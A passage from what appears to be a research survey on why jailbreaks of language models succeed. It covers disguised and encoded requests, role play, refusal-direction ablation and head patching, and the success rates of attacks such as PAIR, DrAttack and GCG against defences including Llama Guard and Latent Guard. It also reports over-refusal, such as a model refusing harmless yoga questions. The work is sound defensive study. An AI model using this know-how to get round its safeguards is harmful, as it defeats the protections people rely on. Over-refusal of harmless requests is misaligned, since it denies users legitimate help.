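Suppose a small model understands 10% of disguised requests and answers 90% of those, a medium one understands 90% and answers 70%, and a large one understands 98% and answers 20%. The attack would succeed 9%, 63% and about 20% of the time, respectively. Someone who tested only the small and medium models would conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, while someone who tested only the medium and large ones would conclude the opposite.

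Published results fit both halves of this pattern. GPT-4 was more vulnerable to Base64-encoded requests than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't read them. Yona and colleagues tested Gemma-3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and found that the smallest often missed the substitute's meaning, while larger models needed less context to pick it up. But with more context, the larger models also recognised and refused the request more often. Yona and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be more vulnerable, which holds in their results when the context is short but less clearly when it is long.

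In these results, the stronger models across different families resisted the attack better. The average score was 88% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 31% on GPT-4o, 16% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. The models also differ in safety training and in how much context they received, so capability alone may not explain the gap.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were also usually harder to attack. In *MetaCipher*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested encoded requests on 12 leading models of May 2025, and the attacks succeeded less often on three of the four reasoning models than on the non-reasoning ones. They suggest that a reasoning model decodes the request in its intermediate steps and then recognises it as harmful. They did not test this explanation, but it fits how transformers work, because writing "cake" in those steps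 puts the plain word where the early layers can process it.

*Three Minds, One Legend* (Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison by turning reasoning on and off in a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reasoning may help against the simplest encodings, but it raised attack success on more complex ones, apparently because the gain in understanding outweighed any gain in recognising harm. All these models are more than a year old, and the results don't show how the two effects balance in current models.

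### Being understood and being detected

People who disguise words on social media face a related trade-off, because a post must pass an automated filter but remain clear to its readers. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered each in seven ways at five levels of intensity, producing 700 items. Seven language models then judged whether statements were misinformation and, in a separate task, tried to restore the original words.

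Fillies and colleagues model the share of readers who understand a message as

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β))),

where d is the amount of alteration, β is the point at which half of the readers still understand, and α sets how steeply understanding falls. They describe detection with a curve of the same shape. A disguise is useful to its author only where understanding is still high and detection has already dropped, so everything depends on which curve falls first.

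For code words, understanding fell before detection in all seven models. Understanding dropped below half after 0.5 to 1.2 replaced words, while detection held until 1.7 to 3.7. The paper gives two detection thresholds for GPT-4o-mini, 2.7 and 3.7, both well above its understanding threshold of 0.85. Models could therefore flag a statement as misinformation without being able to restore its original words. With late meaning, a model would instead understand the words but not refuse.

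The comparison with jailbreaks is limited because restoring the exact words is a stricter test than getting the gist, and judging a statement false is a different task from refusing a request. The altered sentences also lacked the key or explanatory context that a substitution prompt normally supplies. This probably explains why a single code word was so damaging, with GPT-4o-mini restoring it correctly in only 40% of cases. Adding context makes the word easier to understand but also gives the model more evidence of what the request is about, which may be why the larger Gemma models refused more often as the context grew.

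## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse as separate steps

A model that understands a request, disguised or not, still has to turn that understanding into a refusal. If these are separate steps, context can weaken the second and leave the first intact, as the broken-link explanation proposes. Testing this requires measuring the harm signal and the refusal signal separately. Early work found one direction that controlled refusal but did not establish which of the two signals it represented.

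### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They looked for the direction with a difference of means. They ran a model on harmful requests, averaged its hidden states at one layer and one token position, did the same with harmless requests, and subtracted:

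r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless).

As a harmless example, suppose that a model refuses requests for cake recipes but answers requests for bread recipes, and that each hidden state has only two numbers. Two cake requests give (5, 1) and (7, 3), with a mean of (6, 2). Two bread requests give (1, 1) and (3, 3), with a mean of (2, 2). The difference between the means, r, is (4, 0). The second number varies within each group but averages 2 in both, so it cancels out and leaves only the first number, which separates cake from bread.

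An experimenter can use r to edit the model in two ways. Adding it to a bread request at (2, 2) moves that request to (6, 2), the cake average. Removing the direction means subtracting everything a state has along it,

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. A cake request at (6, 2) then becomes (0, 2).

Arditi and colleagues computed r from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at every layer and at each chat-template token after the request. These tokens are fixed markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. They kept the candidate direction that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests while changing little else. Removing it at every layer and token made the models much less likely to refuse 100 harmful requests, and adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on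 the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, so it seems to have little to do with general ability.

Removing the direction did not always produce harmful answers. The edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and 22.6% with it. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%.

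*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each in the hidden states. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests. Pushing the hidden states along any of these directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, and removing directions left other refusal components in place. One direction can therefore control refusal even if the model also represents refusal in other ways.

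Arditi and colleagues also examined a jailbreak that appends an optimised string of characters to the request. On Qwen 1.8B, they ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the optimised string, and with random strings of the same length. The signal along the refusal direction stayed high with the random strings but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the optimised string. It also shifted the attention of the heads that contributed most to the signal from the request to the string itself. The random strings control for length, which the prompt experiments on role play and dialect did not do, and the result suggests that extra text alone does not weaken refusal. The analysis covers only one small model and one optimised string.

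These results don't show what the direction represents, because it comes from groups of requests that differ in both harmfulness and refusal, as does the probe in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could stand for "harm" or "danger". A drop along the direction might mean that the model no longer recognised the harm, or that it recognised the harm and answered anyway.

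### Harm at the end of the request, refusal just before the reply

Zhao and colleagues separated the two possibilities by measuring hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last template token before the reply. The hidden states at both positions can carry information from the whole request. They studied Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, all chat models from 2023 and 2024.

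They chose these positions after finding that models refused harmful requests less often without the template tokens that normally follow a request. Refusals of harmful AdvBench requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama-3-8B, from 100% to 85.3% on Llama-2-7B and from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2-7B. The models apparently make part of the decision to refuse while processing those tokens. However, a prompt without its usual ending is also unfamiliar to a model, which might itself weaken refusal.

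For a more direct test, the team averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that a model had refused and of harmless requests that it had answered. They then scored any other request by

s(h) = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless),

where each μ is one of the averages and cos measures how closely two directions agree. A state with cosines of 0.7 and 0.4 scores +0.3, so it lies closer to the refused harmful requests.

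The two averages have the same confound as the refusal direction. To separate harmfulness from refusal, the team scored requests on which the model had made a mistake. If the score follows harmfulness, harmful requests that the model answered should score above zero, and harmless requests that it refused should score below zero. If the score follows refusal, the signs should be reversed.

At the end of the request, the average scores in all three models followed whether the request was harmful. At the last template token, they followed whether the model refused it, although in Llama 2 this was true only in later layers. Consistent with this, when Llama 2 refused a harmless request, its hidden states at the end of the request usually still clustered with those of harmless requests.

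### A test that separates the two causally

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the model uses the two signals differently, since a difference in scores does not show this. They computed a harm direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the last template token, and pushed hidden states along each. On Llama-3-8B, pushing along the harm direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and pushing along the refusal direction up to 100%. The harm direction was much less effective on the other two models. Because either push can cause a refusal, refusals alone can't distinguish the two directions.

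The team solved this by adding a question after the request. They asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, "No" is the correct answer and also a typical way to start a refusal. Pushing the model towards seeing the request as harmful should therefore change its reply to "Certainly", while pushing it only towards refusing should keep the reply at "No".

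| Edit to a harmless request | Reply to the request itself | Reply when asked whether it could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers | "No" |
| Push along the harm direction | Refuses more often | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Push along the refusal direction | Refuses more often | Mostly stays at "No" |

With harmful requests, pushing the opposite way along the harm direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", but doing so along the refusal direction did not. The harm direction therefore affects the model's judgement of a request, while the refusal direction mostly affects whether the reply starts by agreeing or declining. This is the strongest evidence that the signals are distinct, because pushing along either direction causes refusals, but the two pushes have opposite effects on the answer to the added question.

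A model can apparently stop refusing for a reason that neither score detects. When the team fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, the models began to answer new harmful requests, but their harm scores barely changed. The team reports a similar result for the refusal representation.

### Different attacks leave different patterns

Zhao and colleagues applied the same scores to successful jailbreaks. Optimised strings and adversarial prompt templates generally made the refusal score negative but often left the harm score positive. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the harm score negative too, meaning the model represented the request as harmless.

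A detector that uses only the harm score classed 41.6% of successful persuasion prompts as harmful on Llama-2-7B, 65.0% on Llama-3-8B and 75.0% on Qwen2-7B, so the rest had registered as harmless. The detector caught every successful template attack on both Llama models, but only 53.5% on Qwen2-7B. The same kind of attack can therefore hide harm from one model but not from another.

In July 2026, *HARC* extended the comparison to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using three attacks. DAN gives the model a persona, PAIR has another model rewrite the request repeatedly, and CodeAttack hides the request in a code-completion task. Like Zhao's team, the HARC team measured the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal at the template tokens. They also took measurements during the reply. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B in a late layer, where the two directions were most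 distinct.

| Attack | Harm signal at the request | Refusal signal before the reply | Signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low | Both strong |
| PAIR | Lower than for harmless prompts | High | Both strong |
| CodeAttack | Close to harmless prompts | Close to harmless prompts | Harm moderate, refusal weak or negative |

DAN fits the broken-link explanation, since the model recognised the harm but did not produce the usual refusal signal. CodeAttack fits the explanation that the model fails to recognise the harm. PAIR is harder to explain, because its low harm signal suggests lowered suspicion, but the refusal signal was high and the model answered anyway. That high refusal signal also counts against the paper's general conclusion that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction before the reply begins.

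The patterns are less clear on Qwen2.5-7B. CodeAttack prompts again looked like harmless text at the request. For PAIR prompts, one part of the paper reports moderate to high levels of both signals, but another reports a negative harm signal on both models. The PAIR pattern is therefore better supported on Llama than on Qwen.

Both signals recovered strongly once the model was writing its reply to DAN and PAIR prompts. *HARC* interprets this as recognition that comes too late, after the prompt has committed the model to answering. This is plausible and agrees with the finding in *Any-Depth Alignment* that a harm signal remains readable deep into a harmful answer, but *HARC* did not test it by changing when the signals appeared. *HARC* also took each reading at the token where that type of prompt gave its strongest signal, so the figures show that the signals returned at some point but not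 whether they stayed high.

A late signal of harm can still be useful in principle. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to switch to a refusal after up to 40 harmful tokens, with few failures. If the models in *HARC* did detect harm partway through an answer, they may have continued because they were never trained to stop there. In that case, the delay would matter only because the models don't act on a late signal.

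### Two scores for role play

Chowdhury and colleagues measured both signals in their role-play experiments. They subtracted the average hidden state of the harmless requests from that of the matching harmful ones. Call this difference r when the requests are plain and δ when the same requests are inside a role play. The score is

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It measures how much of the plain difference remains in the role play. If r is (4, 0) and δ is (3, 2), the score is 12/16, or 0.75. If δ is (0.4, 1), the score is 1.6/16, or 0.1. A score near 1 means that the role play has left the difference about as strong as before, and a score near 0 means that little of it remains.

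The team computes the score over the tokens of the request, where they call it harmfulness retention, and over the template tokens that start the reply, where they call it refusal transfer. Among requests that a model had refused in plain form, they compared those it did not refuse in the role play (refusal reversed) with those it still refused (refusal held). "Reversed" includes any reply that was not a refusal, so some of these replies gave no harmful help. The table gives the averages over the last quarter of the layers for AdvBench requests.

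| Model | Request, refusal reversed | Request, refusal held | Start of reply, refusal reversed | Start of reply, refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.803 | 0.834 | 0.141 | 0.297 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.802 | 0.739 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.746 | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.303 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.756 | No cases | 0.067 | No cases |

When role play reversed a refusal, the score in the first three models was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the reply. When the refusal held, the score at the start of the reply was 0.26 to 0.30. HarmBench requests showed the same pattern. Their score was 0.79 to 0.85 at the request, and at the start of the reply it was 0.17 to 0.25 after a reversal and 0.35 to 0.40 when the refusal held.

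The score at the request was about the same whether or not the model went on to refuse. On Gemma and Qwen2.5 it was slightly higher when the refusal was reversed. This is evidence against the idea that these role plays work by lowering suspicion, which predicts a lower harm signal for the requests that got through. The two groups differed in the score at the start of the reply.

But even when the model still refused, that score had dropped to 0.30 or less, so most of the weakening happened whether or not the jailbreak succeeded. The models could evidently refuse with less than a third of the plain difference, and the further drop to around 0.1 coincided with the change from refusing to answering. This resembles the threshold suggested by the behavioural results, where two parts of a role play together often got an answer when one alone did not.

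A low score could mean that the difference had shrunk or that it had changed direction. On Llama, the difference at the start of the reply was about 29% as long as for plain requests and had a cosine of 0.47 with the plain one. At the request, it kept 99% of its length and had a cosine of 0.81. Both changes contributed, but shrinking accompanied reversed refusals more consistently. The difference had shrunk more when the refusal was reversed in all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and role play that had both groups, but it had turned further in only 13 of them.

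### How much the scores show

Some of the contrast between the two positions follows from how the models work. The closing instructions come after the request, so they can't change the hidden states of the request's words, only the later ones, up to the reply. A high score at the request is therefore partly guaranteed for the closing instructions. Persona and scenario text comes before the request and could have lowered the score there, so a high score is more informative for that text.

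The comparison between reversed and held refusals avoids this problem because both groups are measured at the same position. Its weakness is the small number of held refusals. Role play worked so often that on Llama the held group contained between 4 and 64 AdvBench requests, depending on the role play. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using one shared reference for all groups and leaving out the smallest groups. The gap remained, and all 18 of its 95% intervals excluded zero.

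In this part of the study, the plain prompts for Llama and the Qwen models also contained a short default system message that the role-play prompts lacked, so the scores for those models may partly reflect its removal. Gemma showed the same pattern, even though its prompts had no system message in either condition because its chat format doesn't accept them. The missing message is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but its effect on the other models is unknown.

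All these scores describe averages over groups of requests, so they can't show that the harm signal survived for a particular request. A smaller average difference also doesn't mean the model has lost the information, because it might have stored it in another form. The evidence comes from open models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters, because researchers can't read the hidden states of commercial models that they can access only through a service.

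### Restoring refusal by editing hidden states

To test whether the state at the start of the reply affects refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues kept the prompt the same and added back the difference r − δ, which role play had removed. With the best settings, Llama-3.1-8B again refused every AdvBench request that the role play had stopped it from refusing, in all four role plays. Gemma refused 92% to 100% of such requests and Qwen2.5 71% to 100%. The team chose the best settings on the same requests it had used to compute the edits, so these figures are likely to be optimistic. The results for Qwen3 were very uneven, with refusal rising 99.2 points in one role play and 0.2 in another.

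The opposite edit removed the plain difference from plain requests, and up to 96.8% of the replies were no longer refusals. But on Qwen3 with AdvBench requests, it reduced refusals by at most 6.4 points. This direction evidently matters more in some models than in others.

A second set of edits targeted individual parts of the role play. The team computed the average internal change caused by adding a part, reversed it, and tested the edit on 258 AdvBench requests not used to compute it. When the prompt had closing instructions but no persona, reversing the scenario's effect reduced harmful compliance by 13 to 72 points across the four models. With a persona present, the reduction ranged from 68 points on Gemma to none on Qwen3. A part's internal effect therefore depended on the other parts, as its effect on behaviour had in the experiment with all eight combinations. Some of these edits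 also made models refuse harmless requests, so a restored refusal does not show that an edit specifically repaired how the model uses harm information.

### Three attention heads in one model

The most precise edits targeted individual attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They were tested in a role play that presented each request as part of a security exercise. For each request, the team recorded the outputs of three heads in one layer without the role play, then copied them into a run with it. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). Copying the outputs of randomly chosen heads in the same layer did not have this effect. Judge errors could explain the whole reduction only if the judge mislabelled at least 145 of the 516 replies.

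This is strong evidence that the three heads influence the outcome, but the test was not fully independent of earlier work. Although the team did not use the 258 requests to choose the heads, at least 230 of them had appeared in earlier analyses that could have guided where it looked.

Copying in the other direction was less effective. When the team inserted the heads' outputs from runs with the scenario into runs without it, harmful compliance rose by 20.5 points. The heads therefore carry only part of the scenario's effect.

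The closing instructions worked through different components. The largest reduction in harmful compliance, 33.3 points, came from replacing the output of one feed-forward module, the part of a layer that transforms each token's numbers separately. Replacing three attention heads in a later layer reduced it by 29.5 points. In a smaller test of 32 requests, replacing the module and these heads together reduced it by 53.1 points, compared with 40.6 for the module alone and 34.4 for the heads alone.

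Holding the later heads at their original values did not weaken the module's effect, though it should have if the module acted through them. Tests of other later components found no route to the refusal either. The edits show causal influence at several points but do not reveal a complete pathway from recognising harm to refusing.

The function of the heads is also uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the scenario heads distinguish acting out an activity from analysing it. As predicted, copying head outputs between prompts with instructions to act out and prompts with instructions to analyse changed harmful compliance. But copying them between differently worded instructions to analyse, which should have been equivalent, also changed it, so the heads may respond more to the wording than to the distinction.

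### Removing keywords compared with changing the task

Role play leaves the harmful words in place, so it can't show how removing them would affect the same measurements. *SpecCloak* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared reframing a request with removing its harmful words. It put 104 harmful coding tasks to five open models, either as ordinary requests or as engineering specifications, and with or without explicit risk keywords. The table gives the refusal rates.

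| Model | Plain, keywords kept | Plain, keywords removed | Specification, keywords kept | Specification, keywords removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 55% | 9% | 7% |

Removing keywords lowered refusals by 33 to 63 points, consistent with the earlier evidence that refusal depends partly on individual words. The specification lowered them further, even with the keywords still present. Refusals were then already at or near zero, so removing the keywords as well could hardly reduce them more, and the experiment can't show whether one change amplifies the other. The absence of a refusal also doesn't mean that the model produced working harmful code.

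Chen and colleagues measured the models' hidden states at the last token before the reply. Removing keywords moved the average state closer to that of harmless requests, but then adding the specification moved it further away. On Qwen3-8B, the distance to ordinary harmless requests was 715 for the plain harmful requests, 447 after the keywords were removed and 951 after the specification was also added. The specification evidently did not work by making the prompts look like ordinary harmless ones. But in measurements by Zhao and colleagues, the state at this token mainly reflected refusal, so the distances do not show whether the harm signal persisted.

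The specification also strengthened a signal associated with having to output code, which the team had derived from harmless programming tasks. This happened in all five models, with or without keywords. In a control with harmless tasks, asking for code alone raised the signal by 0.17 to 0.49, while laying the request out in separate fields changed it by 0.03 at most. The increase therefore seems to come more from the demand for code than from the layout. This fits competing objectives, in which the tendency to complete a programming task outweighs the tendency to refuse.

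The team did not show that this signal caused the drop in refusals. Its edits used a different direction, the average change from plain requests with keywords to specifications without them. Adding that direction turned every tested refusal into some other reply. However, random edits of the same size also removed 42 of 63 refusals on Qwen3-8B, often by making the output incoherent. On Llama-3-8B, eight random edits each removed between 0 and 53 of 58 refusals. On Llama-2-7B, the one reported random edit removed none of 64.

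These controls matter for all the editing experiments because a large enough disturbance can stop a refusal by breaking the model's output. An edit that restores a coherent refusal, or changes the answer to a separate question about harm, is more informative than one that only stops refusals.

### Which explanations remain for which context

The broken-link explanation has the best support for role play. The harm signal at the request stayed strong, the signal at the start of the reply weakened further when role play reversed refusals, and restoring that signal usually brought the refusals back. Lowered suspicion explains these results poorly. But competing objectives remain a possible explanation, because they predict the same combination of signals and could be why the link breaks. The edits change the refusal whatever the cause in training, so they can't be used to distinguish the two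 explanations.

Lowered suspicion still explains well why persuasive requests succeed when they register as harmless, but many still register as harmful, and it doesn't explain those. It may also explain part of PAIR's effect on Llama-3.1-8B, though the high refusal signal there remains unexplained. For requests hidden in code-completion tasks, the model showed little sign of recognising harm before it replied, so it is possible that safety training didn't cover the wording or that the harmful meaning emerged late. Competing objectives best explain the results for engineering specifications, though the causal evidence is weaker than for role play.

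None of these experiments tested explicit word substitution combined with priming. Chen and colleagues came closest by removing keywords, but they tested neither replacement words with a stated key nor a separate priming sentence.

The two scores used by Chowdhury and colleagues could help settle the question. A priming sentence that follows the request could change only the second score, while substitution could lower the first as well. An experimenter could measure both scores for plain requests, for requests with each change alone, and for requests with both, pairing every disguised harmful request with an equally disguised harmless one. If priming lowered the second score more when substitution had already lowered the first, that would be evidence from inside the model that the two changes amplify each other.

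## What safeguards catch and what they wrongly refuse

Safeguards are another way to test the explanations. If role play breaks the link between recognising harm and refusing, strengthening that link should restore refusals of harmful requests without adding refusals of harmless ones. Both results matter, because a model that refused everything would also stop every jailbreak, but that wouldn't show why jailbreaks work. A developer can intervene in the prompt, the hidden states, the training or the reply, and each choice causes a different amount of over-refusal.

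### Filters on the prompt

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. It misses requests that replace those words with ordinary ones and don't include a key to the substitutions. It also blocks harmless questions, such as how to kill the lights. Adding the substitutes to the list doesn't help, because any ordinary word can serve as one, and a filter that blocked "bridge" and "gravel" would also block routine questions from civil engineers.

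Other common filters look at more than single words. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, ran 17 attacks on nine models, from Vicuna-7B to DeepSeek-V3, using 160 questions in 16 categories. They then repeated the attacks behind eight defences, separately and all together. One defence measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text improbable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎)),

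where T is the number of tokens. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. For random characters it might be in the thousands. Prompt Guard is a small classifier for attack prompts, and Llama Guard 3 is a larger one that labels content as safe or unsafe. The table gives average attack success rates (ASRs) for five of the attacks.

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight |
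|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (fixed persona template) | 62% | 62% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Translation into Zulu | 30% | 4% | 29% | 24% | 4% |
| GCG (optimised string) | 57% | 9% | 12% | 17% | 2% |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 64% | 64% | 56% | 33% | 16% |
| DrAttack (harmless-looking synonyms) | 63% | 63% | 57% | 41% | 36% |

Ordinary safeguards block fixed persona templates. Prompt Guard alone reduced the success rate of all three templates in the study to zero. Attacks that use a new, natural-looking prompt for each request get past safeguards much more often, and perplexity filters don't catch them because the text is fluent.

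The zero for AIM means Prompt Guard must have blocked many questions that the models would have answered if asked plainly, since they answered 42% with no attack and no defence. Prompt Guard evidently responds more to the template than to the question inside it, which makes the zero less reassuring. This fits the explanation based on uncovered wordings, since Prompt Guard barely affected other wordings, such as DrAttack's synonyms.

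DrAttack's success rate behind all eight defences was 36%, lower than the 42% for plain questions with no defences. The plain-question rate ranged from 3% for illegal activities to 94% for questions about disclosing the use of AI. DrAttack's remaining successes could be mostly in the milder categories, but the averages behind the defences aren't broken down by category. DrAttack also uses synonyms rather than arbitrary substitutes with a key and a priming sentence, so how often that combination would get past the defences remains unknown.

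Results on Llama-3.1-8B support the idea that refusal depends partly on particular words. Translating terrorism questions into Zulu worked for 40% of them, while LAA, the strongest attack overall, worked for none. LAA leaves the original question in the prompt. Chu and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards for severe topics target specific English phrases, although each category had only ten questions.

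The defence tests measured attack success and how often prompts got past the filters, but not how often the filters blocked harmless prompts. These false alarms accumulate when a developer stacks filters. If each of eight independent filters blocked 2% of harmless prompts, together they would block about 15% (1 − 0.98⁸).

### Harmless questions in disguise

A developer could also make the model refuse anything that looks encoded. This would stop substitution attacks that include a key, but it would also block harmless puzzles, cipher exercises and private shorthand. Handa and colleagues tested how models already handle such harmless prompts. They used word substitution to disguise 42 harmless questions, three for each of 14 categories. In the first version of their paper, ChatGPT failed on 23, Gemini-Pro on 13 and GPT-4 on 4.

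These counts overstate over-refusal because they include literal misunderstandings. The questions also had no plainly worded control, so some refusals may have been unrelated to the disguise.

GPT-4 did better than ChatGPT on both harmless and harmful requests, which doesn't fit a simple trade-off between caution and safety. ChatGPT failed on more than half of the harmless questions, while GPT-4 failed on about 10%. With priming, ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 50% of the disguised harmful requests, and GPT-4 to 34%. Better decoding could explain why GPT-4 failed on fewer harmless questions, but it would not by itself explain why GPT-4 gave fewer harmful answers.

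In the final version, which tested newer models, the highest over-refusal rate was 16%, for Gemini-1.5-Flash on word substitution. Gemini rarely over-refused with the other ciphers, which it decoded poorly. GPT-4o over-refused most on the two ciphers it decoded best. This pattern suggests that the models recognized a sensitive subject and then refused a harmless question about it, as a word list also does. If looking encoded were enough to trigger refusals, the hardest ciphers should have triggered them too.

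### Reading the harm signal

A guard that uses the model's own harm signal might avoid both errors. Zhao and colleagues built one, called Latent Guard, from the harm score they had used to study jailbreaks. It averages the score over all layers at the last token of the request and classifies the request as harmful if the average is positive. It needs 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to set its reference points. It doesn't need a second model, because the model being guarded computes the hidden states before it begins its reply.

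The team compared it with Llama Guard 3 on jailbreaks that had worked, plain harmful requests that the model had answered, and harmless requests that the model had refused. The harmless requests came from XSTest, a benchmark of such requests that tend to provoke refusals. The table gives the percentage that each guard classified correctly.

| Model and guard | Optimised strings | Persuasion | Templates | Answered harmful | Refused harmless |
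|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 45.5 | 84.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 93.9 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 37.3 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 59.4 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 54.6 | 91.6 |

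Latent Guard did much better on persuasion attacks than Llama Guard 3, which almost always missed them. Among requests the model wrongly refused, Latent Guard's harm score correctly marked 79% to 100% as harmless. A model can therefore refuse requests it recognizes as harmless, as well as answer requests it recognizes as harmful. Linking refusal more closely to recognition could in principle reduce both errors.

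On Qwen2, Latent Guard did much worse than Llama Guard 3 on template attacks and slightly worse on plain harmful requests. The comparison leaves out harmless requests that the model would have answered, which are most of what an ordinary user sends, so it doesn't show whether a guard that corrects many false refusals also introduces new ones.

These tests of Latent Guard didn't include substituted words, and its averaging could be a weakness there. Suppose a disguised request scores −0.2 in the first 20 of 32 layers, before its harmful meaning forms, and +0.2 in the last 12. The average is −0.05, so the guard would pass it. A version that read only the last 12 layers would catch it. If the late-meaning explanation is right, this version should do better than the original on disguised requests and no better on plain ones. Comparing the two would be an easy way to test the explanation.

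### Separating the goal from the framing

Latent Guard checks a request's content for harm, while Farzam and colleagues look for suspicious framing. They model a prompt as a goal G combined with a framing F. Suppose a task's reward minus its penalty is 3 for usefulness and −5 for harm. If a plain framing gives both a weight of 1, the sum is −2, and a language model with a threshold of 0 refuses. If another framing doubles the weight on usefulness, the sum becomes 6 − 5 = 1, and the language model complies. The task is the same in both cases, so a detector that could isolate F should detect the manipulation whatever the goal.

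To isolate it, the team trained a small network to split a hidden state into a goal vector and a framing vector. The training data consists of pairs of prompts that share one factor and differ in the other. A novel's kitchen scene about cake and the same scene about bread share a framing, while the cake scene and a caterer's question about cake share a goal. GPT-4.1 helped to expand existing prompts into a set of 6,269, which gave more than 86,000 pairs of each kind. The network minimises

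L = L_contrastive + λ₁ L_orth + λ₂ L_recon.

The first term pulls together the vectors of prompts that share a factor and pushes other vectors apart. The second penalises overlap between the goal and framing vectors, and the third ensures that the original hidden state can be rebuilt from those two vectors.

The detector, FrameShield, learns what harmless framings look like from about 1,200 benign prompts. It rescales a prompt's framing vector so that every direction has the same variance, drops the directions that explained 80% of the original variation, and sums the squares of the remaining numbers. For example, if the rescaled vector is (1, 4) and FrameShield drops the first number, the score is 16. With one number remaining, 95% of benign prompts should score below 3.84 if their framings follow a normal distribution, so FrameShield flags this prompt. A vector of (3, 1) scores 1 and passes.

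On its own test set, the version that chooses the most informative layer was 74% to 94% accurate across eight models, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield, an earlier detector. Accuracy alone hides the balance between missed jailbreaks and false alarms, but the paper also reports F1 scores. With TP, FP and FN as the shares of caught jailbreaks, false alarms and missed jailbreaks, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Since FP + FN is 1 minus the accuracy a,

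TP = F1 × (1 − a) / (2(1 − F1)).

The version that reads the last layer scored an accuracy of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.70 on Llama-2-7B, so about 49% of all test prompts were jailbreaks it caught and only 9% were harmless prompts it correctly passed. If half of the test prompts were harmless, it flagged about four in five of them. By the same calculation, the detector was far more useful on Llama-3-8B, where it caught about two thirds of the jailbreaks and flagged fewer than one in ten harmless prompts. The intended false-alarm rate was 5%, so the benign reference probably didn't fit on Llama-2-7B.

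The separation is also only partial. On Llama-3-8B, differences in framing explained 22% of the variance in the framing vector, and differences in goal explained 18%. Farzam and colleagues deliberately allow some leakage because the goal and framing must fit together in a coherent prompt. But if the framing vector holds nearly as much information about the goal as about the framing, a successful detection doesn't show that framing caused the jailbreak.

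### Changing the signals by editing and by training

A guard can read a model's hidden states without changing the model. Editing those states can restore refusals directly, but it may also make the model refuse harmless requests. Chowdhury and colleagues edited hidden states to counter the effect of a role-play scenario, and tested this on harmful requests and matched harmless ones. When prompts had closing instructions and no persona, the edit raised refusals of harmful requests by 59.2 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 74.6 on Gemma-2-9B. But scenario edits also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma. On Gemma, the edit seems to have made the model more likely to refuse in general, which would restore refusals under any explanation of how role play works.

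*HARC* tries to be more selective by training the harm and refusal signals to appear together. Let p_harm be the cosine between the hidden state at the end of the request and the harm direction, and p_ref the cosine between the state just before the reply and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the training minimises

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

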